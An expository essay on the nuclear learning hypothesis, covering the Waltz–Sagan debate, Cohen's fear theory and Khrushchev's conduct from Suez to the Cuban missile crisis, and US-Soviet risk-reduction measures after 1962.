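# Nuclear learning and the dangerous early years of new nuclear states

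## What nuclear learning means and what the hypothesis predicts

Nuclear learning is a change in beliefs, skills or procedures about nuclear weapons that comes from observing and interpreting experience. Political scientists use the term mainly about new nuclear states, those in their first years with usable nuclear weapons. According to the nuclear learning hypothesis, these states behave more dangerously than experienced ones and become cautious with time, often only after a crisis that frightens their leaders. The usual example is from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and afterwards dealt with each other more carefully.

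The hypothesis raises the question of whether a state learns caution only by coming close to nuclear war. If so, each new nuclear state will probably go through at least one such crisis, and other governments can do little except try to get through it. If a state can learn from other states' records, it might avoid the crisis. If leaders learn very little either way, a state that has survived its first twenty years with the bomb may be no safer than one that has just acquired it.

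Whether the hypothesis is true matters for government policy. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, political scientists who doubt it, point out in their chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022) that those who accept it treat a newly armed North Korea as a short- or medium-term problem. On that view, the world has to get through some dangerous years, after which deterrence becomes stable.

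### The states that acquired nuclear weapons

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and Narang and Sagan counted nine that still had them in 2022.

| State | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | First test; bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | August 1949 | First test |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | First test |
| France | February 1960 | First test |
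| China | October 1964 | First test |
| Israel | About 1967 | First weapons, by most accounts; Israel has never confirmed having them |
| India | May 1974 | Exploded a device it called peaceful; assembled weapons in the late 1980s; tested again in May 1998 |
| South Africa | About 1980 | Built a few weapons without testing them; dismantled them around 1990 |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s | Able to assemble weapons; first tests in May 1998 |
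| North Korea | October 2006 | First test |

Authors differ on whether a state becomes a nuclear power with its first test, its first weapon or its first reliable missile, and the choice can determine what the evidence shows. In 1981, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz already counted India among seven nuclear powers. Narang and Sagan list India among the powers that emerged after the Cold War. Pakistan claimed six tests in 1998, and Sagan's *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* reports the explanation that five were to match India's tests that month and one was to answer India's 1974 explosion.

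India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil, in the mountains of Kashmir, in 1999. Carnegie Endowment (2026) places the war one year after the 1998 nuclear tests, which makes it look like inexperienced nuclear states acting recklessly. Counting from India's first assembled weapons, though, the war came after roughly a decade of experience.

### How nuclear weapons deter, and why young arsenals are fragile

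Deterrence means dissuading an attacker by threatening punishment. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguishes it from defence, which dissuades by making the attack itself hard to carry out. A state with a purely deterrent force has no defence, so it warns, in effect, that an attack may well succeed but will bring punishment that outweighs the attacker's gains.

The threat of retaliation works only if some weapons would survive an enemy's first attack. A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive and could still be used to retaliate. Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons, including this force, instead of at its cities. Under Waltz's strict definition, a state has a counterforce capability if, by striking first, it could leave the other side with so few missiles and bombers that it would reluctantly accept the remaining retaliation.

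A new nuclear arsenal can be dangerous even if the government that controls it is timid. A new nuclear state usually has only a handful of weapons and little practice in hiding them, which gives a stronger rival two reasons to strike. The rival may strike preventively, to stop the newcomer from acquiring or enlarging an arsenal while that is still possible, or pre-emptively, to blunt an attack it thinks is about to come. The newcomer may fear losing its weapons unless it uses them early. It can put them on alert, disperse them and keep them moving, but the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in a 1958 article, which Narang and Sagan take as their starting point, that these precautions make an accidental or unauthorized war more likely.

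If two rivals both have secure nuclear forces and cannot risk nuclear war, smaller fights between them may seem safer and become more common. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Two experienced nuclear states could become less likely to destroy each other but more likely to exchange artillery fire. Whether researchers find that danger has risen or fallen would then depend on whether they count armed clashes or estimate the risk of nuclear war.

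### What counts as learning

Writers on nuclear learning commonly start from Jack Levy's definition in *Learning and Foreign Policy* (1994), which covers the development of "new beliefs, skills, or procedures" through "observation and interpretation of experience". A government can therefore change its behaviour without learning, for example if it stops threatening its neighbour because its own army has fallen apart.

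Jeffrey Knopf applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 2012 article, which grew out of a conference on what India and Pakistan had learned in the decade after their tests. His definition covers "any new inference drawn by an individual", whether from observation, experience or mentoring. Mentoring is an important addition because it allows people to learn without coming close to war, as when a foreign expert teaches an officer about warhead locks.

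Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, separates factual learning, which concerns the physical effects of the weapons, from inferential learning, which concerns what those effects imply for policy. Levy uses the term causal learning for beliefs about what leads to what, which largely overlaps with inferential learning. The facts are fairly easy to learn, but the inferences are much harder to draw because leaders rarely use or openly brandish nuclear weapons, and it is seldom clear how the weapons affected an outcome. Bell and Miller give the example of Japan's surrender in 1945, which ended the only war in which anyone has used nuclear weapons. Historians still argue over whether the atomic bombs caused the surrender.

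Leaders draw confident lessons anyway. Levy recalls that Truman over Korea, Eden over Suez and Kennedy over Cuba all invoked the lessons of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. He judges that such lessons often influence policy far more than the evidence warrants.

Simple learning changes the means a state uses to reach a goal, and complex learning changes the goal. Pakistan's short-range battlefield nuclear weapons illustrate the difference. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, say that the weapons might count as correct simple learning because they address a tactical problem. But they can be a mistake if the goal is a stable relationship with India, because they can prolong and worsen both sides' insecurity.

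It also matters whether individuals or organizations learn. A president who has had a bad fright retires or dies, and the lesson lasts only if someone writes it into the routines of the organizations that handle the weapons. Khan and Jacobs describe standard operating procedures as one way to do this. The defence official and scholar Peter Lavoy, whose remarks they print, thought that governments rarely learn but can if their leaders challenge basic assumptions and their organizations reward people for doing so. Organizations often fail to give that reward. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's study of the failed American landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which found that subordinates put themselves at personal risk by telling the truth. Bell and Miller note that nuclear secrecy adds to the problem, because few people have access to the information and many of them belong to the military services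 whose plans need questioning.

States can learn from a danger that they or their leaders went through (own-crisis learning) or from what happened to others (vicarious learning). In principle, latecomers have the advantage in vicarious learning because, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Learning*, they can study a large public record and follow, adapt or reject existing models. Pakistan has done some of this. Tasleem and Dalton (2019), in *Nuclear Emulation*, surveyed the writings of prominent Pakistani practitioners and scholars and found considerable similarity to Western Cold War ideas about deterrence, with a few important deviations. Yet the Indian and Pakistani scholars in Khan and Jacobs's project were wary of Cold War models, and the Indians objected that those models were not designed for an opponent willing to use terrorism.

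The last distinction causes the most trouble. In everyday speech, learning means getting better at something, and much of the writing on nuclear learning uses the word this way. It predicts that states will guard against accidents, plan for retaliation, accept that they are vulnerable and discover that nuclear weapons are useful mainly for deterrence. Levy uses the word neutrally, so false lessons also count. Tetlock identified five uses of the word in studies of American and Soviet foreign policy and warned that some are incompatible.

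The neutral usage suits a test better. If only stabilizing lessons count as learning, learning makes states safer by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. The neutral usage also covers destabilizing lessons. Bell and Miller think Pakistan learned that nuclear weapons limit the retaliation it faces and so make aggression easier. *India's Nuclear Counter-Revolution* (O'Donnell 2019) describes India as having grown more willing since 1998 to escalate deliberately against a nuclear-armed rival.

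### Three claims inside the hypothesis

The hypothesis combines three claims that could be true or false separately. One is that new nuclear states are more dangerous than experienced ones. Michael Horowitz reached this conclusion in a 2009 statistical study. The claim would be weakened if states got into as many armed disputes in their thirtieth nuclear year as in their third, or if they had got into just as many before they had the bomb. Their earlier behaviour matters because states do not acquire nuclear weapons at random. Waltz lists seven motives, and most come down to fear of a rival or doubt about an ally, so a new nuclear state may look reckless simply because it is surrounded by enemies.

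Another claim is that crises make nuclear states cautious. Michael Cohen traces restraint to the fear that leaders feel in a nuclear crisis. In more general work on learning, Reiter (1994) similarly proposed in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* that states tend to draw lessons only from high-impact events such as large wars and economic depressions. An organization that runs a hazardous technology can sometimes learn from a series of small, tolerable failures, but Levy observes that statesmen facing threats to national security have less scope for this. States cannot learn by experimenting with small nuclear wars, so a near miss may be the most vivid lesson available.

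The claim about crises would be weakened if a state became careful without ever having had a serious scare, or had several and became bolder. India and Pakistan may fit the second pattern. The Carnegie Endowment lists militarized crises between them in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and finds that India raised the intensity and scope of its response over the last three. A defender of the claim could reply that none of these crises was frightening enough, but that reply is fair only if someone can say in advance how frightening a crisis has to be. Otherwise, any crisis that didn't lead to caution could be dismissed as not frightening enough.

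The remaining claim is that each new nuclear state has to go through this learning process itself. This is the most pessimistic part of the hypothesis, and scholars who accept the rest disagree about it. The claim would fail if later nuclear states adopted safeguards or restraint early and cited other states' experience as the reason, or if each new nuclear state settled down faster than the one before. Borrowed vocabulary is weak evidence of such learning, because officers can write fluently about deterrence in the language of American strategists and still plan a war like Kargil. The test has to be what the state built, ordered and refrained from doing.

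A new nuclear state's early years could also be more dangerous than its later ones even if nobody learns anything. For example, its first missiles might stand in the open, tempting a rival to destroy them. Putting missiles on submarines would remove that temptation without changing anyone's beliefs.

### Waltz and Sagan

The dispute between Waltz and Scott Sagan gave the argument over new nuclear states its lasting form. Each made his case in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

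Waltz thought that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely because governments would be less likely to miscalculate its outcome. In his account, governments start conventional wars because they can hope to win, and because defeat, if it comes, is distant and limited. An attacker facing a nuclear-armed state can easily foresee that it could lose about as many cities as the other side has deliverable warheads, and it doesn't need a precise estimate to be deterred. Waltz thought even a small arsenal was enough. He imagined a minor power with ten real weapons and ten dummies, whose enemy could never be sure of destroying all the real ones.

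He acknowledged that arsenals start out crude. Every nuclear state, he wrote, must pass through such a period, and every one so far had kept control of its weapons. Washington and Moscow had survived theirs even though they were most hostile when their forces were primitive and lopsided.

Waltz also wrote that the slow spread of nuclear weapons "gives states time to learn to live with ...". This seems inconsistent with his argument that the danger is obvious to any ruler at once, since such rulers would not need time to learn. Knopf argues that leaders have to learn what a nuclear explosion does and which actions make one more likely, so the caution that Waltz treats as a product of the weapons must be learned. Leaders may also acquire other beliefs, such as faith in nuclear superiority. Knopf concludes that the stability Waltz predicts depends on rivals drawing similar lessons, and that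 even then accidents remain possible.

In *More Will Be Worse*, a revision of a 1994 article, Sagan accepts that leaders mean to act rationally. His objection is that military organizations handle the weapons, and these organizations work by routine, search for information where they have found it before, and contain units with their own interests. He argues that stable deterrence has three requirements: no preventive war while one side is still building its arsenal, forces on both sides that can survive a first strike, and no accidental or unauthorized use. Waltz expects states to meet these requirements because doing so is in their interest, but Sagan expects organizations to fall short.

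Sagan's most detailed argument concerns why military officers favor preventive war. Officers prefer offensive plans, which let them choose when and how to fight. They are trained to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, and they leave the political aftermath to civilians. All this makes "better now than later" sound sensible to them. He treats the United States as a hard test for his theory because it has a professional military under strong civilian control. Problems that appear even there should be worse in states where officers run the government or where an insecure regime promotes them for loyalty.

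Sagan is pessimistic about how well old nuclear states learn, as well as new ones. After studying American false alarms and accidents, he concluded that "the learning process was severely constrained" (quoted in Bell and Miller). He compares the superpowers' Cold War to a walk across thin ice, where one safe crossing is little proof that the next will be safe. He urges the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newest nuclear states, with very small arsenals, weapon components stored apart and civilians in charge of the warheads. If he is right, experience can leave a state with more dangerous habits than a new nuclear state has.

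Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) points out that a single disaster would vindicate Sagan, whereas Waltz's view has to hold in every case. That is a good reason for governments to plan around Sagan's fears, but it does not settle which view better describes ordinary nuclear behaviour. Decades without nuclear war are consistent with both.

### Other reasons a nuclear state might calm down

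Learning is hard to prove even where a state's conduct clearly improves. The best evidence is a record of what leaders and officers believed before and after an event, together with a change in orders or equipment that they themselves traced to it. Without such a record, the same improvement could have other causes:

- The rivals settled the dispute that had brought them close to war, which is how Bell and Miller account for the drop in nuclear crises between Washington and Moscow after the early 1960s.
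- The military balance changed, so that both sides had forces able to survive a first strike and neither had a reason to hurry.
- Leaders were cautious from the start, as most of Waltz's argument implies, and the early years only look worse in hindsight.
- The state was lucky, which is Narang and Sagan's main explanation for why recent crises involving India, Pakistan and North Korea have not escalated further.

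## The first two nuclear states up to the Cuban missile crisis, 1945 to 1962

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949. According to Bell's *Nuclear Reactions* (2021), it had traditionally stayed out of European conflicts, but after the war it built a worldwide network of alliances and bases while demobilizing its armed forces. Bell argues that the bomb made American promises to distant allies credible without the large armies that such promises would once have required. The first nuclear state therefore took on more commitments abroad than before, mostly to protect other countries.

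Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, counts the Korean War as an early American crisis of inexperience, but concedes that the uncertainty of the early Cold War helped cause it and that fear may have played no part. The Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev is a much better test of his theory, because Khrushchev made open nuclear threats for years and then largely stopped.

### What Soviet leaders knew about nuclear war

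Joseph Stalin, who ruled when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, thought another world war was inevitable as long as imperialism survived, and his government planned to fight it with nuclear weapons. His successors soon had doubts, which the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko trace through Soviet archives in *MAD, not Marx* (2018). In March 1954 the prime minister, Georgii Malenkov, said publicly that a nuclear war could destroy world civilization. A few weeks later Khrushchev, then head of the Communist Party, received an article by Igor Kurchatov, the physicist behind the Soviet bomb, which concluded that massive use of the weapons would annihilate the warring states. When Khrushchev called him for an explanation, Kurchatov said the article understated the danger.

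Khrushchev used Malenkov's speech against him in their struggle for power, but by the end of 1955 he had come to share Malenkov's view. A Soviet hydrogen bomb test that November destroyed almost everything within five kilometres and had visible effects 300 to 400 kilometres away, even though the designers had reduced its power. In February 1956 Khrushchev announced that both blocs now had weapons that made war unthinkable. He later recalled losing several nights' sleep over Kurchatov's report, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons".

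This was factual learning from reports and tests, before any crisis. But it didn't stop him from making threats. In Craig and Radchenko's account, he felt he could frighten other governments at little risk because he was sure that none of them would allow a nuclear war.

### Threats from Suez to Berlin

Khrushchev was already making such threats in January 1956, when he asked a visiting Iranian delegation whether they would find it interesting to catch several hydrogen bombs. The most famous threat came that autumn. Britain, France and Israel had invaded Egypt after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal. On 5 November Moscow sent the British and French prime ministers letters hinting that a more powerful state with modern destructive weapons might attack their countries if they did not stop.

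Cohen calls the threat a bluff. Craig and Radchenko note that the invasion failed for reasons unrelated to the threat, but Khrushchev believed that he had forced Britain and France to give up. Nasser did not share this belief, and Khrushchev later complained to him about it. Khrushchev's son Sergei said his father had learned that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect", a false lesson that Khrushchev then acted on.

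In August 1958, China began shelling islands held by Taiwan and did not consult Khrushchev first. He felt he had to stand by his ally, so he publicly warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union would answer a nuclear attack on China in kind. Craig and Radchenko think the episode unsettled him because it showed that Mao could pull him into a war. The next year Khrushchev broke a promise to give China a prototype bomb.

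Two months after that warning he started a crisis of his own over West Berlin, which Western troops occupied although it lay deep inside communist East Germany. On 10 November 1958 he announced that he would give the East Germans control of access to the city. According to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Berlin Crisis 1958-1962*, he calmed a Polish delegation's fears of war by pointing out how far the strategic balance had shifted since 1953. On 27 November he demanded that Western forces leave within six months.

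Khrushchev put the chance of a general war over Berlin at about five percent, then backed away almost at once. In January 1959 he sent an envoy to tell Washington that his demand was not an ultimatum, and in February he told the British prime minister that the deadline had no particular significance. The deadline passed without incident, and Eisenhower invited him to the United States.

Cohen argues that the Soviet Union could reliably hit the United States with nuclear missiles from 1959, and considers the next four years the most dangerous of the Cold War. The dates only partly fit his argument. Khrushchev made his threats over Suez and issued his first Berlin ultimatum before he had these missiles. When the first intercontinental missiles, about a dozen, entered service around the turn of 1960, he was pursuing better relations with Washington. He proposed to cut at least a million men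 from the army because he thought even this small missile force was enough to deter an attack. In February 1960 he suggested to his colleagues that the Soviet Union offer to destroy all its missiles.

The thaw ended that May, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and Eisenhower refused to apologize. Khrushchev met the new president, John F. Kennedy, in Vienna in June 1961 and renewed his ultimatum on Berlin. Meanwhile, skilled workers were leaving East Germany across the open border. In August Khrushchev had a wall built around West Berlin, which stopped them from leaving but did not force the Western troops out. He never signed the treaty with East Germany that he had threatened. In October, partly to recover the prestige he had lost, he had his scientists explode a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history.

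### Cuba and what Khrushchev gave up

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. Historians still disagree about his reasons. Scholars used to see the decision mainly as a quick way to make up for a shortage of long-range missiles. Russian historians later put more weight on his wish to protect Fidel Castro's revolution from an American invasion. Craig and Radchenko stress prestige, arguing that Khrushchev wanted the same rights as the United States, which had bases on the Soviet border.

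The Presidium, the party's top decision-making body, met late on 22 October, when its members knew only that Kennedy was about to speak about Cuba. Notes of the meeting, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), show that they discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing. The defence minister advised them to wait, to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using their own. Kennedy then announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. The next morning the Soviet leaders ordered most of the ships still on their way to turn back, but let one carrying nuclear warheads continue to a nearby Cuban port.

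On 25 October Khrushchev proposed removing the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and the rest of the Presidium agreed. On 26 October he wrote to Kennedy that only "lunatics or suicides" would attack the United States, since it would respond in kind. According to the archive's summary of the Presidium's meeting of 27 October, he dictated a letter that also asked for the removal of American bases in Turkey and Pakistan. Craig and Radchenko say that the letter he sent mentioned only the American missiles in Turkey, and that by then he was willing to settle for his original terms.

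On 28 October Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's demand to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. He had the reply read out over the radio because he feared that a delay could lead to war, and Castro learned of the deal from the broadcast. In return, Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and had secretly agreed to remove the US missiles from Turkey.

Cohen lists what Khrushchev conceded in the following months. He did not try to put missiles back in Cuba, accepted the Western presence in West Berlin, gave ground in the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban, and settled for milder communist revolutions in Iraq and Laos than he had wanted.

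### Cohen's fear theory

Cohen explains this change by what Khrushchev felt. He set out the argument in the 2015 article and developed it in a book, *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), which treats the Soviet Union and Pakistan in depth. It applies mainly to leaders who want to change the status quo, and it has four steps:

1. The leader judges nuclear threats by the examples that come most easily to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. If an early threat seems to have worked, he concludes that threats are safe and effective.
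2. He makes more threats, issues ultimatums or seizes territory, until an opponent pushes back and a nuclear crisis follows.
3. In the crisis he fears imminent nuclear war, while believing that he has some control over whether it happens.
4. Afterwards he avoids any policy that he thinks could bring him back to the brink, including ultimatums, land grabs and limited uses of force.

Fear is essential to the theory. Cohen thinks that a healthy respect for nuclear weapons is not enough to make an aggressive leader change course, and that reading history cannot replace the experience of fear, so the theory allows for almost no vicarious learning. Cohen finds the same pattern in Mao in 1969 and in Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in 2002.

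Under the condition about control, fear will not restrain a leader who believes that an enemy is about to overthrow him whatever he does. Cohen thinks that such a leader is most likely to use nuclear weapons at that point, so he advises the United States not to threaten a newly nuclear Iran with attack. Castro had no nuclear weapons of his own, but he behaved as this condition would suggest, and he drew the opposite conclusion from Khrushchev's during the same week. On the night of 26 October, he wrote to Khrushchev that an American attack was almost certain within 72 hours, and urged the Soviet Union to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded to occupy the island.

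In *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, Cohen compares his explanation with two others, which Kang summarizes in a review of the book. One, based on Waltz, holds that leaders learn from earlier nuclear powers and show restraint from the start, but Khrushchev plainly didn't. The other holds that leaders make threats to show their resolve and back down when the opponent sends a costly signal of his own. Cohen objects that leaders often persist after receiving such a signal.

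The summer of 1961 gives this objection some support. Kennedy gave a tough speech on Berlin on 25 July, with a military build-up under way. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Excerpts from Khrushchev's Comments at Conference of First Secretaries* (1961) records that ten days later Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact allies that Kennedy had tried to frighten them and "then got scared himself". Yet nine days after that, Khrushchev closed the border in Berlin but left the Western troops where they were. He may have taken Kennedy's signal more seriously than he told his allies.

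Reviewers have generally welcomed the book. Robert Jervis, a leading theorist of nuclear deterrence, called it a significant contribution because most writers ignore how a nuclear state's behaviour changes over time. Kang doubts that a handful of cases can support a general rule, and points out that Cohen never explains how an opponent's pushback produces the fear. Leaders learn that they are in danger through their intelligence services, officers, allies and the press, and Cohen says little about any of these.

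### From the laboratory to the Kremlin

The psychological evidence comes from studies of fear and risk, including work by Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner in 2001 and a national field experiment on terrorism by Lerner and others in 2003. Cohen describes laboratory studies in which participants who saw frightening images, such as snakes or the attacks of 11 September 2001, accepted less risk in later choices than people who had not seen them. The effect was slight when people believed they had no control over what they feared. Cohen gives the example that nobody runs from a bear if they think escape is impossible.

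Cohen also needs this effect to last for years, to cover a whole class of foreign policies and to hold for someone who has spent decades surviving in politics. A few choices made after looking at a picture can't establish any of that. He says fear affects world leaders much more strongly than undergraduates. It's reasonable to think the prospect of nuclear war frightens people more than a photograph of a snake, but he offers no measurement. Leaders also decide in groups, where a frightened leader may have to justify himself to calmer colleagues.

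A further difficulty for Cohen is that a crisis can produce anger as well as fear. The studies that Cohen cites compare the two emotions, and one from 2006 is subtitled "Anger Wants a Fight and Fear Wants 'Them' to Go Away". Khrushchev was furious about the U-2 in 1960, and he responded by wrecking a summit and threatening to build more missiles. To predict what a leader will do after a crisis, Cohen would need to know which emotion was stronger.

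### Was Khrushchev afraid over Berlin and over Cuba?

Cohen says that Khrushchev feared imminent nuclear war over Cuba but not over Berlin. He uses "fear" to mean that a leader "genuinely expects nuclear escalation and massive destruction within hours or days".

On Berlin, Khrushchev's own words mostly support him. On 8 July 1961 he told Yugoslavia's foreign minister that the chance of war was five percent, and later in the same conversation that it was "even less". According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev and K. Popovic* (1961), he also recalled an earlier crisis over Syria, when he had sent marshals to the Turkish and Iranian borders to hold exercises. This fits the availability heuristic, since he was recalling an earlier success while taking a new risk. In August he admitted to his allies that a clash was possible and that he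 was running a risk, but he said he did not believe there would be a war.

He had reason to sound confident because he needed these governments' support. Craig and Radchenko think he was more worried than he let on. They argue that his fear of causing a nuclear war by accident made him back away in 1959, and that in 1961 he tried to scare the Americans and "very much ended up scaring himself". Such fear still fell short of expecting a nuclear attack within days, so Cohen's distinction holds if his definition is strict.

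The Cuban evidence is less straightforward than Cohen's article suggests. He writes that Khrushchev began to feel this fear after Kennedy announced the quarantine, and quotes him telling the Presidium, "We started out and then got afraid", followed by a remark about the tragic possibility of a big war. The two remarks match notes from separate meetings, and Cohen reverses their order. Khrushchev spoke of the tragic possibility on 22 October, before he had received the text of Kennedy's speech. The remark about being afraid, which the archive translates as "We began and got cold feet", comes from the meeting of 25 October. Khrushchev had just said that the initiative was in Soviet hands and that "there is no need to be afraid".

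At that meeting Khrushchev also joked that Kennedy was the frightened one, and said that the missiles could go back to Cuba later if necessary. He may have been hiding his own fear, and the notes are only a brief summary. Still, he calmly proposed the withdrawal as a trade three days before he announced it, and two days after proposing it he was bargaining for more.

The evidence that Khrushchev was really afraid is stronger for the last two days of the crisis. By then Soviet forces had shot down an American plane over Cuba, and Castro's letter had arrived. The archive's notes on the Presidium meeting of 28 October suggest that Khrushchev probably thought Kennedy had run out of patience. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, two days later that they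 had been "truly on the verge of war", and that he had used the radio because other channels might have been too slow. He couldn't be sure that Castro was wrong about an American attack. He also said that he had rejected Castro's proposal especially because there was still a chance to avert war, which is close to the partial sense of control that Cohen's theory requires.

Khrushchev also had an interest in describing the danger as extreme, because he had to defend a retreat that China and Cuba saw as surrender. He had the same reason to say in December 1962 that he had of course been scared, and was glad of it if his fear had helped to prevent a war. Even so, he announced a major concession by radio and let Cuba find out from the broadcast, which suggests he really was frightened.

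In a footnote, Cohen proposes that historians infer leaders' beliefs from their actions. If mobilizations and diplomacy show that nuclear war was imminent, he argues, the leaders who ordered those steps must have believed it was. This makes fear easier to find but weakens the test. In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev suspended planned troop cuts, raised military spending and talked of putting tanks along the whole East German border. If preparations like these count as evidence of fear, it is harder to say that Berlin did not frighten him.

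Craig and Radchenko's main challenge is that Khrushchev had known since the mid-1950s, years before the Cuban crisis, that nuclear war was unacceptable, and he had already backed down over Berlin. Their evidence explains well why he retreated once a crisis became dangerous, but not why he kept starting crises or why he stopped after 1962. Cohen's theory addresses why he stopped. The two accounts are compatible if Khrushchev learned from scientists that he must not fight a nuclear war, and learned from the Cuban crisis that his threats could start one.

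The Berlin concession is still a problem for Cohen. Craig and Radchenko report that by January 1962, nine months before the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev was telling his colleagues that he was content with the situation in the city. The wall had solved his most urgent problem there. He kept raising Berlin with the Americans that autumn, but he told Novotný that he did so to distract them from Cuba. The change had largely taken place by January, so fear of nuclear war in October can't be the main reason for it.

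### Did Soviet weakness cause the retreat?

Khrushchev may simply have backed down because the United States had many more missiles. He knew how weak he was. In February 1960 he told India's prime minister that destroying the United States would take 300 intercontinental missiles, at a time when he had about a dozen. The Kennedy administration made his bluff harder to sustain with a public message about American nuclear strength, timed for the Soviet party congress of October 1961, according to the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*. At a Moscow reception soon after the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev seemed to concede an American lead, Time's *Rumblings in the Realm* reported.

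Cohen replies that the balance of nuclear and conventional power "hardly changed" when the Soviet challenges stopped, so it cannot explain why they stopped. He adds that Kennedy had no way to prevent another ultimatum on Berlin or another attempt to put missiles in Cuba. He supports his claim about the balance with Horowitz's statistical study but gives no missile counts.

The claim is wrong about missiles. The number of American intercontinental missiles rose from 63 in 1961 to 424 in 1964, according to *The Kennedy–Khrushchev Vienna Summit (1961)*, and Kennedy ordered 23 more submarines with 16 missiles each. Khrushchev was falling further behind as he became more careful.

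A better argument for Cohen is that the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in 1958 and 1961 as well as in 1962, and its weakness did not stop Khrushchev from issuing ultimatums. It may even have encouraged him to send missiles to Cuba. Weakness alone doesn't explain the timing, although the Americans' growing knowledge of it might. Khrushchev also believed that he needed very few weapons to deter an attack. After visiting the United States, he thought Eisenhower would consider even one nuclear explosion in an American city too many.

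Khrushchev's conduct after Cuba can't show whether weakness or fear restrained him, because he stayed in power for only two more years and the Soviet Union remained weaker throughout. If weakness had held Moscow back, it should have resumed nuclear threats over Berlin or something of similar value once it had a large force able to survive a first strike, which Craig and Radchenko date to the late 1960s. If fear had held it back, and Khrushchev's successors shared that fear, the threats should not have resumed even then.

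### Did the lesson reach his successors?

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. Leonid Brezhnev took over the party and Alexei Kosygin became prime minister. In *Fear and loathing*, Cohen (2018) argues that fear at the brink of nuclear war moderates leaders "and their successors". He explains in the 2015 article that successors will probably have lived through the same fear.

That is plausible for these two men. Both attended the Presidium meetings of 22–23, 25 and 28 October, and both were present when Khrushchev told Novotný how close to war they had come. Both spoke at the first of those meetings, though the note-taker did not record what they said. They heard the discussion of tactical nuclear weapons and approved the withdrawal.

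They had also heard Khrushchev call the outcome a victory. He told Novotný that the missiles had won an American promise not to invade Cuba and had made the Americans understand, perhaps for the first time, that Soviet weapons were at least as strong as their own. A listener could have concluded that nuclear gambles were too dangerous to repeat, or that this one had succeeded. He could also have decided that the mistake was attempting it from a position of weakness, and the remedy was to build more missiles.

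Cohen's mechanism makes it difficult for anyone outside that room to learn the lesson. If only personal fear produces restraint, later leaders who know about Cuba only from others should be as willing to take risks as Khrushchev was in 1958. If they are careful anyway, they must have learned from somebody else's crisis or from rules that the frightened generation left behind, and Cohen would be wrong that the experience has no substitute.

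## What Washington and Moscow changed after Cuba, 1963 to 1991

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force that could survive a first strike, which Khrushchev had lacked, but it did not use it to threaten Berlin again. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, notes that Moscow chose diplomacy, and by 1971 it had signed a treaty on Germany's postwar borders and an agreement with the Western powers on Berlin. Soviet weakness therefore can't fully explain the restraint that followed the Cuban crisis. The two governments may have learned to avoid such confrontations, or they may have settled the dispute that caused them.

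Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for learning. *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) divides the nuclear relationship into five areas and finds "different degrees of learning" in them. Cohen's theory depends on the fear of a few leaders, while Nye looks at how people at all levels of government gradually come to share an understanding of what nuclear weapons require. In his account, even people who were far from the Presidium or the White House in October 1962 could learn caution.

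### Nye's five areas

**Destructive power.** Leaders on both sides came to accept that a nuclear war would ruin them, and Nye thinks they became less inclined to use nuclear weapons for political pressure. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Neither man had taken part in the decisions of October 1962, so their view did not come from the kind of personal fear Cohen describes in Khrushchev.

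Nye cites a 1965 exchange in which a Soviet general, Talenskii, called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve political ends. Some officers resisted this view. A lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament".

The clearest changes concerned accidents and crisis communication. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. The hotline is good evidence of learning because it addressed the slow communication that had led Khrushchev to announce his retreat by radio.

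In 1971 Washington and Moscow signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. In 1972 they agreed on rules for incidents at sea that required their warships to stop practising attacks on each other at close quarters. The United States also fitted many weapons with permissive action links, coded locks against unauthorized use. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centers, as Hermann describes in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*.

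Both governments came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a threat to themselves. In 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing above ground, to show he was serious about negotiating. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed a couple of months later, according to IGCC's *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*. The treaty left underground tests legal but made it much harder for a country without nuclear weapons to develop them.

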